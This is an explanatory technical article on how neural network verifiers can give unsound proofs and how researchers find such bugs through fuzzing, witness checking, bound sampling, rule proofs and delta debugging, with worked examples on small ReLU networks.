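# Testing neural network verifiers with planted counterexamples and fuzzing

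## What a verifier claims and how the claim can be false

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a statement about a network's behavior holds for every input in some region, or to find an input in that region for which it fails. The network is a function that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and outputs other numbers, such as one score for each class an image might belong to. The most common non-linear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Testing a network on a sample of inputs can miss failures, because a change too small for a person to notice can flip the network's answer, and nobody can try every small change. Verifiers are meant to rule out such failures with a proof.

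Verifiers are also large pieces of software. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable. The worst bugs make a verifier report a false property as proved. Researchers look for these bugs by giving verifiers problems with known answers and by comparing the answers of different tools, notably at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

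### The problem and its two answers

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the verification problem as h(x) > 0 for all x in C. Here C is the set of allowed inputs, and h(x) is computed from the network's output and is positive exactly when that output is acceptable.

The usual case is the robustness of a classifier. Let x₀ be an image that belongs to class t, and let C contain every image whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. C is a box, also called the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀. Let h(x) be the score of class t minus the highest score of any other class. If h is positive throughout the box, changing each value by at most ε cannot alter the classification. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and a common choice of ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Even if each value moves only in whole steps, the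 box can hold 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Verifiers can also check properties other than robustness. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has rules for particular encounters. For example, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rank a strong turn to either side as the worst option.

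Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, call a verifier's two answers SAT and UNSAT, terms borrowed from solvers for logical formulas. The formula describes a failure of the property, meaning an input x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. SAT, for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, so the property is false. That input is called a counterexample, or witness. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds. An instance, or query, consists of one network, one property and one time limit.

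A one-input network is enough to show everything that follows. Its output is y = ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), where x ranges from −1 to 1. Only the first neuron is active for positive x, so y = x, and only the second is active for negative x, so y = −0.5x. The graph is a lopsided V that rises to 0.5 at x = −1 and to 1 at x = 1. The property y ≤ 1.2 is therefore true, and h(x) = 1.2 − y is never below 0.2. The property y ≤ 0.8 is false, and x = 1 is a counterexample.

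### Attack, bounds and splitting

Many verifiers first look for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes little compute. The attack picks a starting point in C, takes a small step in the direction that lowers h fastest, moves the point back into C if it has left, and repeats. Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.8. From x = 0.3, the attack climbs the right arm of the V, and y soon passes 0.8, where the counterexamples begin. From x = −0.4, it climbs the left arm, moving further from a counterexample with every step, and gets stuck at x = −1, where y is only 0.5. Restarting from random points helps, but ten random starts would still all fail about once in a thousand tries, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds.

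To prove a property, the verifier uses bound propagation, which starts from the limits on the input and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 1.5. That upper limit is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.2. For y to reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that the two neurons share an input.

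The leading tools keep more of this information by bounding each neuron with a linear function instead of a fixed number. On [−1, 1], the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z). So y is at most (x + 1)/2 + 0.5(1 − x)/2, which simplifies to 0.75 + 0.25x and never exceeds 1. This proves y ≤ 1.2. In a deep network, however, the slack in each line accumulates from layer to layer, and linear bounds can also become too loose to prove the property.

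Branch and bound handles loose limits by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Suppose we return to plain intervals and split the input at 0. On [0, 1] the second neuron gives zero and y is at most 1. On [−1, 0] the first neuron gives zero and y is at most 0.5. Both limits are below 1.2 and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the verifier returns UNSAT. For y ≤ 0.8, the left case passes but the right case does not, so the verifier keeps working on the right half until it finds a counterexample such as x = 1.

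Verifiers split either the input region, as here, or a neuron. Splitting a neuron creates one case where ReLU gives zero and one where it passes its input through, and each further neuron can double the number of cases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, note that the search can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which is why a verifier often runs out of time and gives no verdict. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, the winning tool that year, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

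SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the same competition, runs PGD, then linear bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and other methods. But it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Part of that gap arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results on fewer benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that a simple attack can find most of the SAT answers, while most of the UNSAT answers depend on the more elaborate code, where there is more room for mistakes.

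### Sound methods, unsound programs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as their failure on y ≤ 1.2 shows. A program that ran PGD and returned UNSAT whenever the attack failed would be complete and badly unsound. Branch and bound on a ReLU network can be both sound and complete, given enough time.

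A few tools are openly unsound. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its UNSAT results as "high-confidence but unsound". Most verifiers use a method that has been mathematically proved sound, but the program may not implement the method correctly. A soundness bug is an implementation error that can make the program return a wrong UNSAT, a claimed proof of a property that has a counterexample.

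Suppose a verifier is checking the property y ≤ 0.8 on the small network. It splits the network at x = 0, but a bug in how it stores unfinished cases makes it lose the branch x ≥ 0. On the remaining branch, y never exceeds 0.5, so the verifier returns UNSAT, even though x = 1 gives y = 1, which violates the property.

A test exposes this bug only when the property is false and any initial attack misses the counterexample. The same verifier also returns UNSAT for y ≤ 1.2, which is correct, so no test on a true property would expose the missing branch. Many tests on false properties would also miss it. If the verifier begins with PGD and the attack reaches x = 1, the verifier correctly returns SAT and stops before the faulty code runs.

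Real soundness bugs can be just as mundane. Zhou and colleagues traced one to the way auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds, handled average pooling. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of the values in the window at each position. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without any warning, for networks where the window moves by a different distance.

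Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because most verifiers reason about real numbers while deployed networks compute in floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that an adversary who controls the weights can exploit this difference to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of operations in deployment and misbehave in response. This problem is separate from implementation bugs, since a verifier with flawless code would also miss it.

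### Only one of the answers comes with evidence

Anyone can check a SAT answer by confirming that the witness lies in the allowed region, running the network on it once, and seeing whether the output violates the property. Suppose a verifier answers SAT for y ≤ 0.8. The witness x = 1 passes this check. The witness x = 1.3 fails because it lies outside the region, and x = 0.7 fails because its output, 0.7, satisfies the property. A wrong SAT is a claimed violation whose witness is missing or fails the check.

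An UNSAT answer usually comes with no evidence. It is a claim about every input in the region, so no single run of the network can confirm it. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this difference from SAT, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete and every SAT answer to an NP-complete problem has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Isac and colleagues point out that a way to give every UNSAT answer similarly short evidence would prove that NP = coNP, a major open question in computer science.

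A few verifiers can produce long evidence for an UNSAT verdict. Isac and colleagues designed a certificate in the form of a tree that records each split and, at the end of each branch, the arithmetic that rules the branch out. A separate, much simpler program checks the tree. For y ≤ 1.2 on the small network, the tree would hold the split at 0 and the limits 1 and 0.5. The checker would reject a proof from the verifier that lost a branch, because it would find nothing for x ≥ 0. The group added certificates to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested them on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had answered with UNSAT. The whole certificate passed for 97 of them. In the other 16, a total of 77 branches failed, out of more than 1.4 million in the whole experiment. An independent solver confirmed that the verdict on each of the 77 was right even though its certificate was not.

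Certificates are still not the norm, and the organisers of VNN-COMP list mandatory proofs for UNSAT as a longer-term goal. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports only a handful of attempts to produce certificates and describes the results as extremely large. Its method shrinks the proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark. The alternative is to prove the verifier's code correct, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls "commonly intractable".

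Without certificates, the main way to catch a wrong UNSAT is to have another verifier answer SAT on the same query. In *DelBugV*, Elsaleh and Katz (2023) determine which verifier is at fault by running the network on the witness that the SAT verifier must supply. If the witness violates the property, the verifier that answered UNSAT is wrong. If it does not, the verifier that answered SAT is at fault, and Elsaleh and Katz then treat the other as the trustworthy one.

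The second half of that rule is weaker than the first. A valid witness proves an UNSAT answer false, but an invalid witness shows only that the verifier that returned it made an error. Suppose one verifier drops the right-hand branch and returns UNSAT for y ≤ 0.8, while a second returns SAT with the invalid witness x = 0.7. Checking the witness reveals only the second verifier's error, so the first appears reliable even though its answer is false.

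When no tool answers SAT, there is no counterexample to check. Agreement on UNSAT is some evidence that a property holds, but less than the number of tools suggests, because verifiers share code. α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, both took their bounds from auto_LiRPA, so the pooling error affected both, and comparing them could not have been relied on to reveal it. If every tool runs out of time, the true answer stays unknown. If a new verifier later returns UNSAT on such an instance, it may have a better method, or it may have failed to check half the cases, which would also make it faster. As Zhou and colleagues observe, ordinary benchmarks don't provide the correct answer needed to tell which happened.

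## Fuzzing verifiers: mutated queries, disagreements and checks on internal bounds

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. This is easy to set up when failures are obvious, such as crashes. But a wrong UNSAT looks like a correct one, so a fuzzer for verifiers also needs a way to tell which answers are wrong. Xie and Zhang (2022) used differential testing in *DeepGalaxy*. Their program gives each query to several verifiers and treats disagreement as evidence of a bug. As far as they knew, nobody had tested neural network verifiers automatically before.

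### Mutating the network and the property

The user of DeepGalaxy supplies a seed network, a seed property, the verifiers to test and a maximum number of rounds. The program keeps a pool of queries, which at first holds only the seed. In each round it picks a query from the pool, applies a randomly chosen mutation and runs every verifier on the result. If any two answers differ, it stops and outputs a bug report. If they all agree, it adds the mutated query to the pool and begins another round. A crash also counts as a bug.

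The user also chooses how the program picks its next query. Random selection takes any query in the pool, recency-aware selection takes the newest, and mixed selection chooses at random between these two rules. The choice affects how far the queries drift from the seed. Suppose each round adds one query. After 50 rounds of recency-aware selection, the newest query has 50 mutations. Under random selection it has four or five on average, because many rounds go back to an early query.

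Five of the mutations, which Xie and Zhang took from earlier work on testing networks rather than verifiers, change the network. The one-input network y = ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, can show what each one does. Here, ReLU(x) is called the right neuron, since it is active for positive x, and ReLU(−x) the left neuron.

| Mutation | Change to the network | Example on the one-input network |
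|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to the weights, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 | The right neuron's output weight goes from 1 to 1.3, so y can reach 1.3 |
| Weight shuffling | Shuffles the incoming weights of one neuron | The output weights trade places, giving y = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero | Blocking the right neuron leaves y = 0.5 ReLU(−x) |
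| Neuron activation inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's value just before the activation function | Flipping the right neuron gives y = 1.5 ReLU(−x) |
| Neuron switch | Swaps two neurons in the same layer | The V is mirrored, as with weight shuffling |

The other four mutations change the property. They add a random value to a constant, subtract a random value from a constant, remove a constant, or swap two constants. In Xie and Zhang's example, the seed property allows an image to change by a distance of up to 0.1, and adding 0.05 raises this to 0.15. On the small network, subtracting 0.4 from the limit in y ≤ 1.2 gives y ≤ 0.8, which is false.

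A small mutation can turn a harmless bug into a wrong verdict. Suppose a verifier has a mistake in the code that bounds −x. The upper limit should be 1, because the largest value of −x comes from the smallest x, but the faulty code uses the largest x for both limits. It therefore computes that −x is always −1 and that the left neuron always outputs 0. The verifier still gives correct verdicts on the original network. It computes that y is at most 1, which happens to be true, and proves y ≤ 1.2. It cannot prove y ≤ 0.8, so it keeps searching and finds the counterexample x = 1.

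Shuffling the output weights gives y = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The faulty code still ignores the ReLU(−x) neuron and computes that y is at most 0.5, so it returns UNSAT for the property y ≤ 0.8, although x = −1 gives y = 1. A verifier without the bug returns SAT, and DeepGalaxy reports the disagreement.

### Five bugs, two of them confirmed

Xie and Zhang tested three verifiers. Marabou turns the query into constraints for a solver that combines logic with arithmetic. ERAN computes, for each layer, a geometric shape guaranteed to contain every value the layer can produce. Neurify propagates intervals, tightens them with linear bounds and refines them where they are too loose. The seed network was a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The seed property was robustness at a distance of 0.1. A round took 39.6 seconds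 on average on a machine with an Intel i5 processor, so the machine could run roughly 2,200 a day.

The paper reports five bugs: two in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both bugs in their tool and fixed one. The developers of Marabou and Neurify had not confirmed the other three when the paper appeared.

Xie and Zhang counted crashes and disagreements together and did not say which were which, so anywhere from none to all of the five bugs could be soundness bugs. They also did not report the total number of rounds they ran or compare the selection rules or the mutations with one another. The experiment shows that random mutation can find real defects in verifiers, but not how often it does.

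Verifiers can also disagree without either being wrong. ERAN is fast but incomplete, so it often fails to prove a true property and can return "unknown" where Marabou correctly returns UNSAT. The published algorithm checks whether the results are equal and has no separate rule for such cases. Xie and Zhang inspected the reported bugs by hand before sending them to developers, which would have helped remove false alarms.

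DeepGalaxy also treats a verifier as faulty when its answer differs from all the others, which can wrongly blame a correct verifier. Suppose two verifiers share the bug that ignores the left neuron, and both return UNSAT for y ≤ 0.8 on the shuffled network. A third returns SAT with the witness x = −1. Running the network once on x = −1 shows that the majority is wrong. A year later, Elsaleh and Katz checked the witness this way instead of taking a vote.

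DeepGalaxy's results are also old for this field. None of its three verifiers was among the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers there combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Xie and Zhang had planned to mutate the verifiers' settings as well, start from larger networks such as AlexNet, and test more kinds of verifier. Much of the later work has instead focused on the steps before and after comparing verifiers. Elsaleh and Katz shrink a failing query until a developer can understand it. Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain hidden counterexamples chosen in advance.

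### What a comparison misses

Differential testing depends on at least one verifier getting the answer right. Tools that share a library can share its bugs, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with the pooling error in auto_LiRPA. Verifiers with separate code can also share errors. Ladner and colleagues cite two of the papers whose methods α,β-CROWN uses as sources for Bright, a 2026 entrant from the University of Kent. If one of those papers contained a mistake, both teams could implement it faithfully, and their verifiers could agree on a false proof.

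Rounding is another common cause of error. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results because they did not account for floating-point rounding. Comparing the verifiers would reveal this problem only on queries where rounding led them to different verdicts. Szász and colleagues address the wider gap between a network's mathematical definition and its behavior when deployed. They say that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of the deployed network. On a query that exploits this gap, all the verifiers could agree and still be wrong about the deployed network.

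Zhou and colleagues point out that on the hardest instances there may also be no second answer to compare. Comparison is therefore least informative on the instances where a new method is most valuable. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck each proved 68 properties on the lsnc-relu benchmark, and no other entrant proved any. On the challenging-certified-training benchmark, named after a kind of training that makes networks easier to verify, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6, so at least five of α,β-CROWN's proofs had no match from Vibecheck.

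This limits a fuzzer to queries that several verifiers can finish, which favours small networks and leaves code that only runs on large ones untested. The available mutations also limit what a fuzzer can test. DeepGalaxy's network mutations change weights, signs or the positions of neurons, but none adds a new kind of layer. Its seed network had only fully connected layers, so it could not have produced a pooling layer, which was needed to trigger the auto_LiRPA bug. Better seeds would fix this, but only if someone thinks to include the right kind of layer.

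Comparing verifiers can also raise false alarms. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for properties, had no standard parser. Each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Two correct verifiers could then disagree because they had interpreted the same file differently. Version 2.0, released in 2026, comes with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

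Numerical tolerance causes similar trouble at the edge of the region. The property y ≤ 1 holds on the original small network with zero margin. A verifier that accepts inputs up to 1.0001 will return SAT with x = 1.0001, while a stricter one returns UNSAT. Each result is correct for the range of inputs that the verifier accepts.

### Generating formulas with known answers

Testers of SMT solvers can avoid several of these problems. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers or other data has a solution. Xie and Zhang cite Yinyang, a fuzzer for solvers such as Z3 and CVC4. It fuses two formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, and the answer to the fused formula follows from the answers to its parts.

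The formula x > 3 has a solution, and so does y < 1. They share no variable, so "x > 3 and y < 1" must have a solution too. A solver could still treat the halves separately, so a tester might tie them together by defining z = x + y and replacing x with z − y. The formula becomes "z − y > 3, y < 1 and z = x + y", which x = 4, y = 0, z = 4 solves. If a solver returns UNSAT, it has a bug. Joining two unsatisfiable formulas with "or" must give another unsatisfiable formula, so a solver that returns SAT for it also has a bug, and neither test needs a second solver for comparison.

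DeepGalaxy's mutations have no such guarantee. The property y ≤ 1.2 is true on the original network, but flipping the right neuron gives y = 1.5 ReLU(−x), which reaches 1.5 and makes the property false. Even if the tester knew the correct answer for the seed, they would not know the answer for the mutated query after one round.

Some changes to a network preserve the answer. Swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it. If a verifier returns SAT with a valid witness before such a change and UNSAT after it, the two answers contradict each other. Researchers have since built queries with known answers in other ways. For example, *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* presents a tool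 that alters networks to make verification harder while keeping what the paper calls "verifiable ground truth".

### Checking the bounds instead of the verdict

A tester can also check the bounds that a single verifier computes internally. Bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, which must hold for every input in the region. The tester can pick an input from the region, run the network on it and compare each neuron's value with its bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves that they are unsound, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the property is true.

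The bug that ignores the left neuron shows how much this can add. On the original network the faulty verifier gives the right verdict for both y ≤ 1.2 and y ≤ 0.8, so comparing verdicts reveals nothing. Now run the network on x = −0.4 and look at the neurons:

| Quantity | Correct limits | Limits from the faulty code | Value at x = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x | −1 to 1 | −1 to −1 | 0.4 |
| Right neuron, ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
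| Left neuron, ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0.4 |
| Output y | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |

The output is within its limits, but the left neuron and its input, −x, are not. Every input except x = 1 violates the faulty limits on −x, so a single random input is almost certain to expose the bug. A tester who compared only the outputs of the two ReLU neurons would need a negative x, and half of random inputs are negative. The check also shows that the error first appears at the step that computes −x.

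Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, of the University of New South Wales, presented a method of this kind in Montreal in July 2026, in a talk listed in the FSE (2026) conference programme as "Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete–Abstract Consistency". "Concrete" refers to running the network on an actual input, and "abstract" to computing bounds for a whole set of inputs at once. Sui is also on the two-person team behind ACT, a verifier that entered VNN-COMP that year. The team writes in the competition report that ACT compares sampled concrete runs with its abstract bounds to detect unsoundness in verifier implementations, but gives no figures for the bugs found this way. ACT also includes a fuzzer, which looks for failures in the network under test rather than in the verifier.

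ACT still gave wrong answers even though it had the check available. Ladner and colleagues count ten results from ACT that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, seven of them on a benchmark called dist-shift. ACT proved all 64 of that benchmark's true properties and gave a valid counterexample for one of the eight false ones, so the seven bad results were all on false properties. For each, ACT returned either UNSAT or SAT with a missing or invalid witness, and the totals don't show which. The difference matters because a bad witness can come from code that has nothing to do with bounds. The other three bad results were on ACAS Xu, where ACT found counterexamples for 46 of the 47 false properties. At least two of those three were therefore probably wrong SAT answers, which a check on bounds is not designed to prevent.

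### Bugs that sampling can miss

Random inputs expose large errors in the bounds much more easily than small ones, but they can miss large errors too. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, so its largest possible value is 100, and a faulty verifier computes an upper bound of 50. If the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly at random, positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 5.8. A sum above 50 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean, so a billion random inputs would almost certainly not produce one.

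Setting every input to 1 exposes the error. The right input is harder to guess for neurons deeper in a network, so a tester could use PGD to push a neuron's value towards its claimed limit. PGD can get stuck, as it can when searching for a counterexample, but the tester can try thousands of neurons and needs only one violation to show that a bound is wrong.

Branch and bound makes sampling harder. After a split, the new bounds apply only to inputs in one branch, so the tester has to find inputs in that branch. If each split cuts the region in half, only about one random input in a million falls in a given branch after 20 splits. This makes the bounds deepest in the search, where the most elaborate code runs, the hardest to check.

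Correct bounds also do not guarantee a correct verdict. The verifier that loses the branch x ≥ 0 of the small network correctly computes that y is at most 0.5 on the branch it keeps. Every negative input passes the check, but the verifier still returns a wrong UNSAT for y ≤ 0.8. To expose this bug, a tester would also have to check whether every sampled input belongs to a branch the verifier has finished, which x = 0.3 does not.

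A mistake in reading the network can also go undetected. ACT, like many tools, first translates the network into its own internal form. If that translation is wrong and the tester runs the translated network, the concrete values and the bounds will agree, but both will describe the wrong network. Running the original file in separate software avoids this but introduces small rounding differences, so the tester has to allow some tolerance and will miss errors smaller than that.

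### Proving the rules that produce the bounds

Sampling checks the bounds for one query at a time. A more ambitious approach is to prove that the rules for computing them are sound for every query. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a small programming language for writing such rules and an automatic check of their soundness. To test the check, its developers put random bugs into the rules of existing verifiers, replacing plus with minus, maximum with minimum, or a lower limit with an upper one, much like the mistake in the code that bounds −x. The check detected the unsoundness in every operation they tried, usually in under a second for the basic ones.

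*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes ProveSound, the procedure behind this approach. It analyzes a symbolic network, whose weights and values are unknowns, so one proof covers every actual network within the procedure's size limits. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values for the unknowns, which a developer can turn into a concrete network that breaks the rule, whereas a fuzzer would find such a network only by chance.

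The proof applies to the rule as written in the special language. The leading verifiers implement their rules in other code, such as the PyTorch and CUDA programs that auto_LiRPA runs on graphics processors, and a bug can enter there even when the rule is right. *TorchLean* (2026), which defines networks and their bounds in the proof language Lean, states that its theorems hold for a specified model of execution and that the match with real CUDA hardware is a separate assumption. Sampling concrete inputs tests the code that actually runs, but only on the queries and inputs that somebody tries.

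## Shrinking a failing query until the bug can be found

Once a valid counterexample has refuted a verifier's UNSAT answer, the developer knows the verifier has a bug but not where it is. Even an ACAS Xu network, small by current standards, has 310 neurons and 13,000 weights, and a verifier may work through thousands of branches before it answers. Most of the numbers it computes will be right, and the wrong ones may not look unusual. Checking bounds on concrete inputs can narrow the search for some bugs but not all.

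Developers of SMT solvers have the same problem. Kremer, Niemetz and Preiner (2021) write in *ddSMT 2.0* that analysing a large failing input by hand is often infeasible, and that developers usually find the cause much faster with a minimal working example, the smallest input that still triggers the fault.

Delta debugging shrinks a failing input automatically. It simplifies part of the input, reruns the faulty program, and keeps the change only if the program still fails. *WDD* (2024) describes the original algorithm, ddmin, as a kind of binary search over a list of elements, such as the lines of a file. If one line out of 1,000 causes a crash, ddmin can isolate it in about ten rounds of halving.

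A neural network is harder to shrink. If a tool deletes a neuron from one layer but keeps the next layer's weights for it, the verifier will reject the file before it reaches the bug. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) notes that developers have to customise delta debugging for each input format, which takes time and expertise. Elsaleh and Katz did this for neural networks with their tool DelBugV. They knew of no earlier use of delta debugging in neural network verification.

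### The loop

DelBugV takes a failing query, the faulty verifier and, in most cases, a reference verifier that gives the correct answer. It simplifies the network and leaves the property alone, because most properties are already simple and the size of the network has a large effect on how long verifiers take. The loop has four steps:

1. List the possible simplifications of the current network, starting with those likely to remove the most neurons.
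2. Apply the next simplification on the list and run the verifiers on the result.
3. If the failure persists, keep the smaller network and return to step 1. Otherwise, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Stop when every simplification on the list has failed, or when time runs out.

The failure persists if the faulty verifier returns SAT with an invalid witness, or if the two verifiers return opposite verdicts. If a verifier crashes or times out, DelBugV can't compare verdicts, so it discards the new network unless the faulty verifier has already returned an invalid witness.

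Elsaleh and Katz say that confirming a wrong UNSAT always requires a reference verifier. The invalid witness is enough to confirm a wrong SAT.

### Three ways to simplify a network

Every simplification uses a guide input, the counterexample that one of the two verifiers returned. The aim is to make the network smaller while changing its behavior as little as possible, especially on that input.

The most powerful method removes a whole layer of ReLUs. DelBugV runs the network on the guide input and records which neurons are active. It replaces each active ReLU with a function that passes its input through unchanged, and each inactive one with zero. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can multiply its weights into those of the next layer and delete it.

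DelBugV must first convert convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, into ordinary fully connected ones. This can temporarily make the network's description much larger. One network in the evaluation has a convolutional layer with 3,072 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so the converted layer's weight matrix has about 12.6 million entries, most of them zero.

The last method merges two neurons in the same layer. If both are active or both inactive on the guide input, DelBugV averages their incoming weights and biases, then sets the merged neuron's outgoing weights so that the next layer receives the same total as before. If only one of the pair is active, DelBugV deletes the inactive one.

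Elsaleh and Katz tested several orders for these steps and chose to start with convolutional layers, then simplify fully connected layers from the output back towards the input, and merge neurons last. The order of merging had little effect on the network's final size but greatly affected the work involved. On five queries, 37.2% of attempted merges succeeded when DelBugV picked pairs in arbitrary order. The rate rose to 75.9% when it tried pairs of inactive neurons first, then pairs of active ones, and favoured pairs with similar values within each group. Both orders shrank the networks by 96% on average.

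### A worked example

Elsaleh and Katz illustrate the methods on a network with one input, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The input x ranges from 5 to 10. The first hidden layer computes

- a₁ = ReLU(10 − 5x)
- a₂ = ReLU(−2.5 − 0.5x)
- a₃ = ReLU(7 − x)

and the second computes

- b₁ = ReLU(8 + 0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃)
- b₂ = ReLU(2 + 0.5a₂)
- b₃ = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃).

The output is y = 0.25b₁ + 2b₂ + 0.5b₃. At x = 5 the first layer gives 0, 0 and 2, the second gives 4, 2 and 0, and y is 5.

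Suppose the property is y ≥ 5.5, which x = 5 violates. The faulty verifier computes bounds before it looks for counterexamples. It has the bug from the fuzzing example, so when it multiplies x by a negative weight, it uses the largest x for both bounds. It therefore treats x as 10 throughout the first layer, computes that a₁, a₂ and a₃ are always zero and that y is always 6, and returns UNSAT. The reference verifier returns SAT with the witness x = 5, which becomes the guide input.

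DelBugV starts with the second hidden layer. At x = 5, b₁ and b₂ are active and b₃ is not, so the output becomes 0.25(8 + 0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃) + 2(2 + 0.5a₂), which simplifies to 6 + 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃. The two verifiers still disagree, so DelBugV keeps the change.

| Network | Neurons | Faulty verifier | Reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | UNSAT | SAT | Start |
| y = 6 + 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃ | 5 | UNSAT | SAT | Keep |
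| y = 2.5 + 0.5x | 2 | SAT | SAT | Discard |
| y = 6 + 0.675 ReLU(3.75 − 2.75x) − 0.5a₃ | 4 | UNSAT | SAT | Keep |
| y = 6 − 0.5 ReLU(7 − x) | 3 | UNSAT | SAT | Keep |

Next, DelBugV tries to remove the other hidden layer. Only a₃ is active at x = 5, so the output becomes 6 − 0.5(7 − x), or 2.5 + 0.5x. This network has no negative weights, so the bug has no effect and both verifiers return SAT. DelBugV discards the network and tries merging instead.

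DelBugV merges the neurons a₁ and a₂, which are both inactive at x = 5, where their values before the ReLU are −15 and −5. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of −2.75, the average of −5 and −0.5, and a bias of 3.75. Its outgoing weight is 2(0.2 × 15 + 0.75 × 5)/(15 + 5), or 0.675. The verifiers still disagree after the merge. In the next round DelBugV deletes the merged neuron, because it is inactive while a₃ is active. The only option left is to remove the last ReLU, but that makes the bug disappear again, so the loop stops.

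The developer now has a network with one hidden neuron. The mistake is easy to see because the true range of 7 − x is −3 to 2, but the faulty verifier computes −3 for both limits. The discarded network also helps locate the bug, because it lacks the negative weight and doesn't trigger the bug.

### When the true answer changes

Simplifying a network can change the correct verdict. For example, the property y ≤ 6.5 on the same range holds for the original network, where y never exceeds 6, but fails for y = 2.5 + 0.5x, which reaches 7.5 at x = 10. Suppose a verifier wrongly returns SAT on the original network, then correctly returns SAT with the witness x = 10 on the simplified one. A tool that still used UNSAT as the correct verdict would record the second answer as the same bug. DelBugV avoids this by rerunning the reference verifier after every change.

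ddSMT's *Common Scenarios* guide gives the same advice for formulas. SMT files can include their expected answer. The guide warns against relying on it during delta debugging, because a simplification can reverse the true answer while the bug remains. It recommends comparing the solver's answer with a reference solver's instead.

The reference verifier can also be wrong. In what Elsaleh and Katz call a "flip", the faulty verifier gives the right answer after a simplification and the reference gives the wrong one. The two still disagree, so DelBugV continues, but it is now shrinking a query that exposes a bug in the reference. They consider this unlikely because each simplification changes the network only locally. They suggest using several reference verifiers and requiring them all to agree.

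Checking more witnesses would remove the need to trust the reference verifier. The published algorithm keeps a network whenever the two verdicts differ, even if the suspect verifier has returned SAT with a valid witness. It also never runs the network on the reference verifier's witness. A stricter rule would keep a network only if the suspect verifier returns SAT with an invalid witness, or if it returns UNSAT and the reference verifier supplies a valid counterexample.

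A tool could work without a reference verifier once it has a valid counterexample. When DelBugV simplifies hidden layers, its formulas preserve the output on the guide input, apart from rounding. In the example, x = 5 gives y = 5 on every network in the table. If the tool kept the same guide input throughout, that input would remain a counterexample, so any UNSAT answer would be wrong. Elsaleh and Katz don't use this shortcut, but they hope a theoretical analysis of their methods will reduce the need for reference verifiers.

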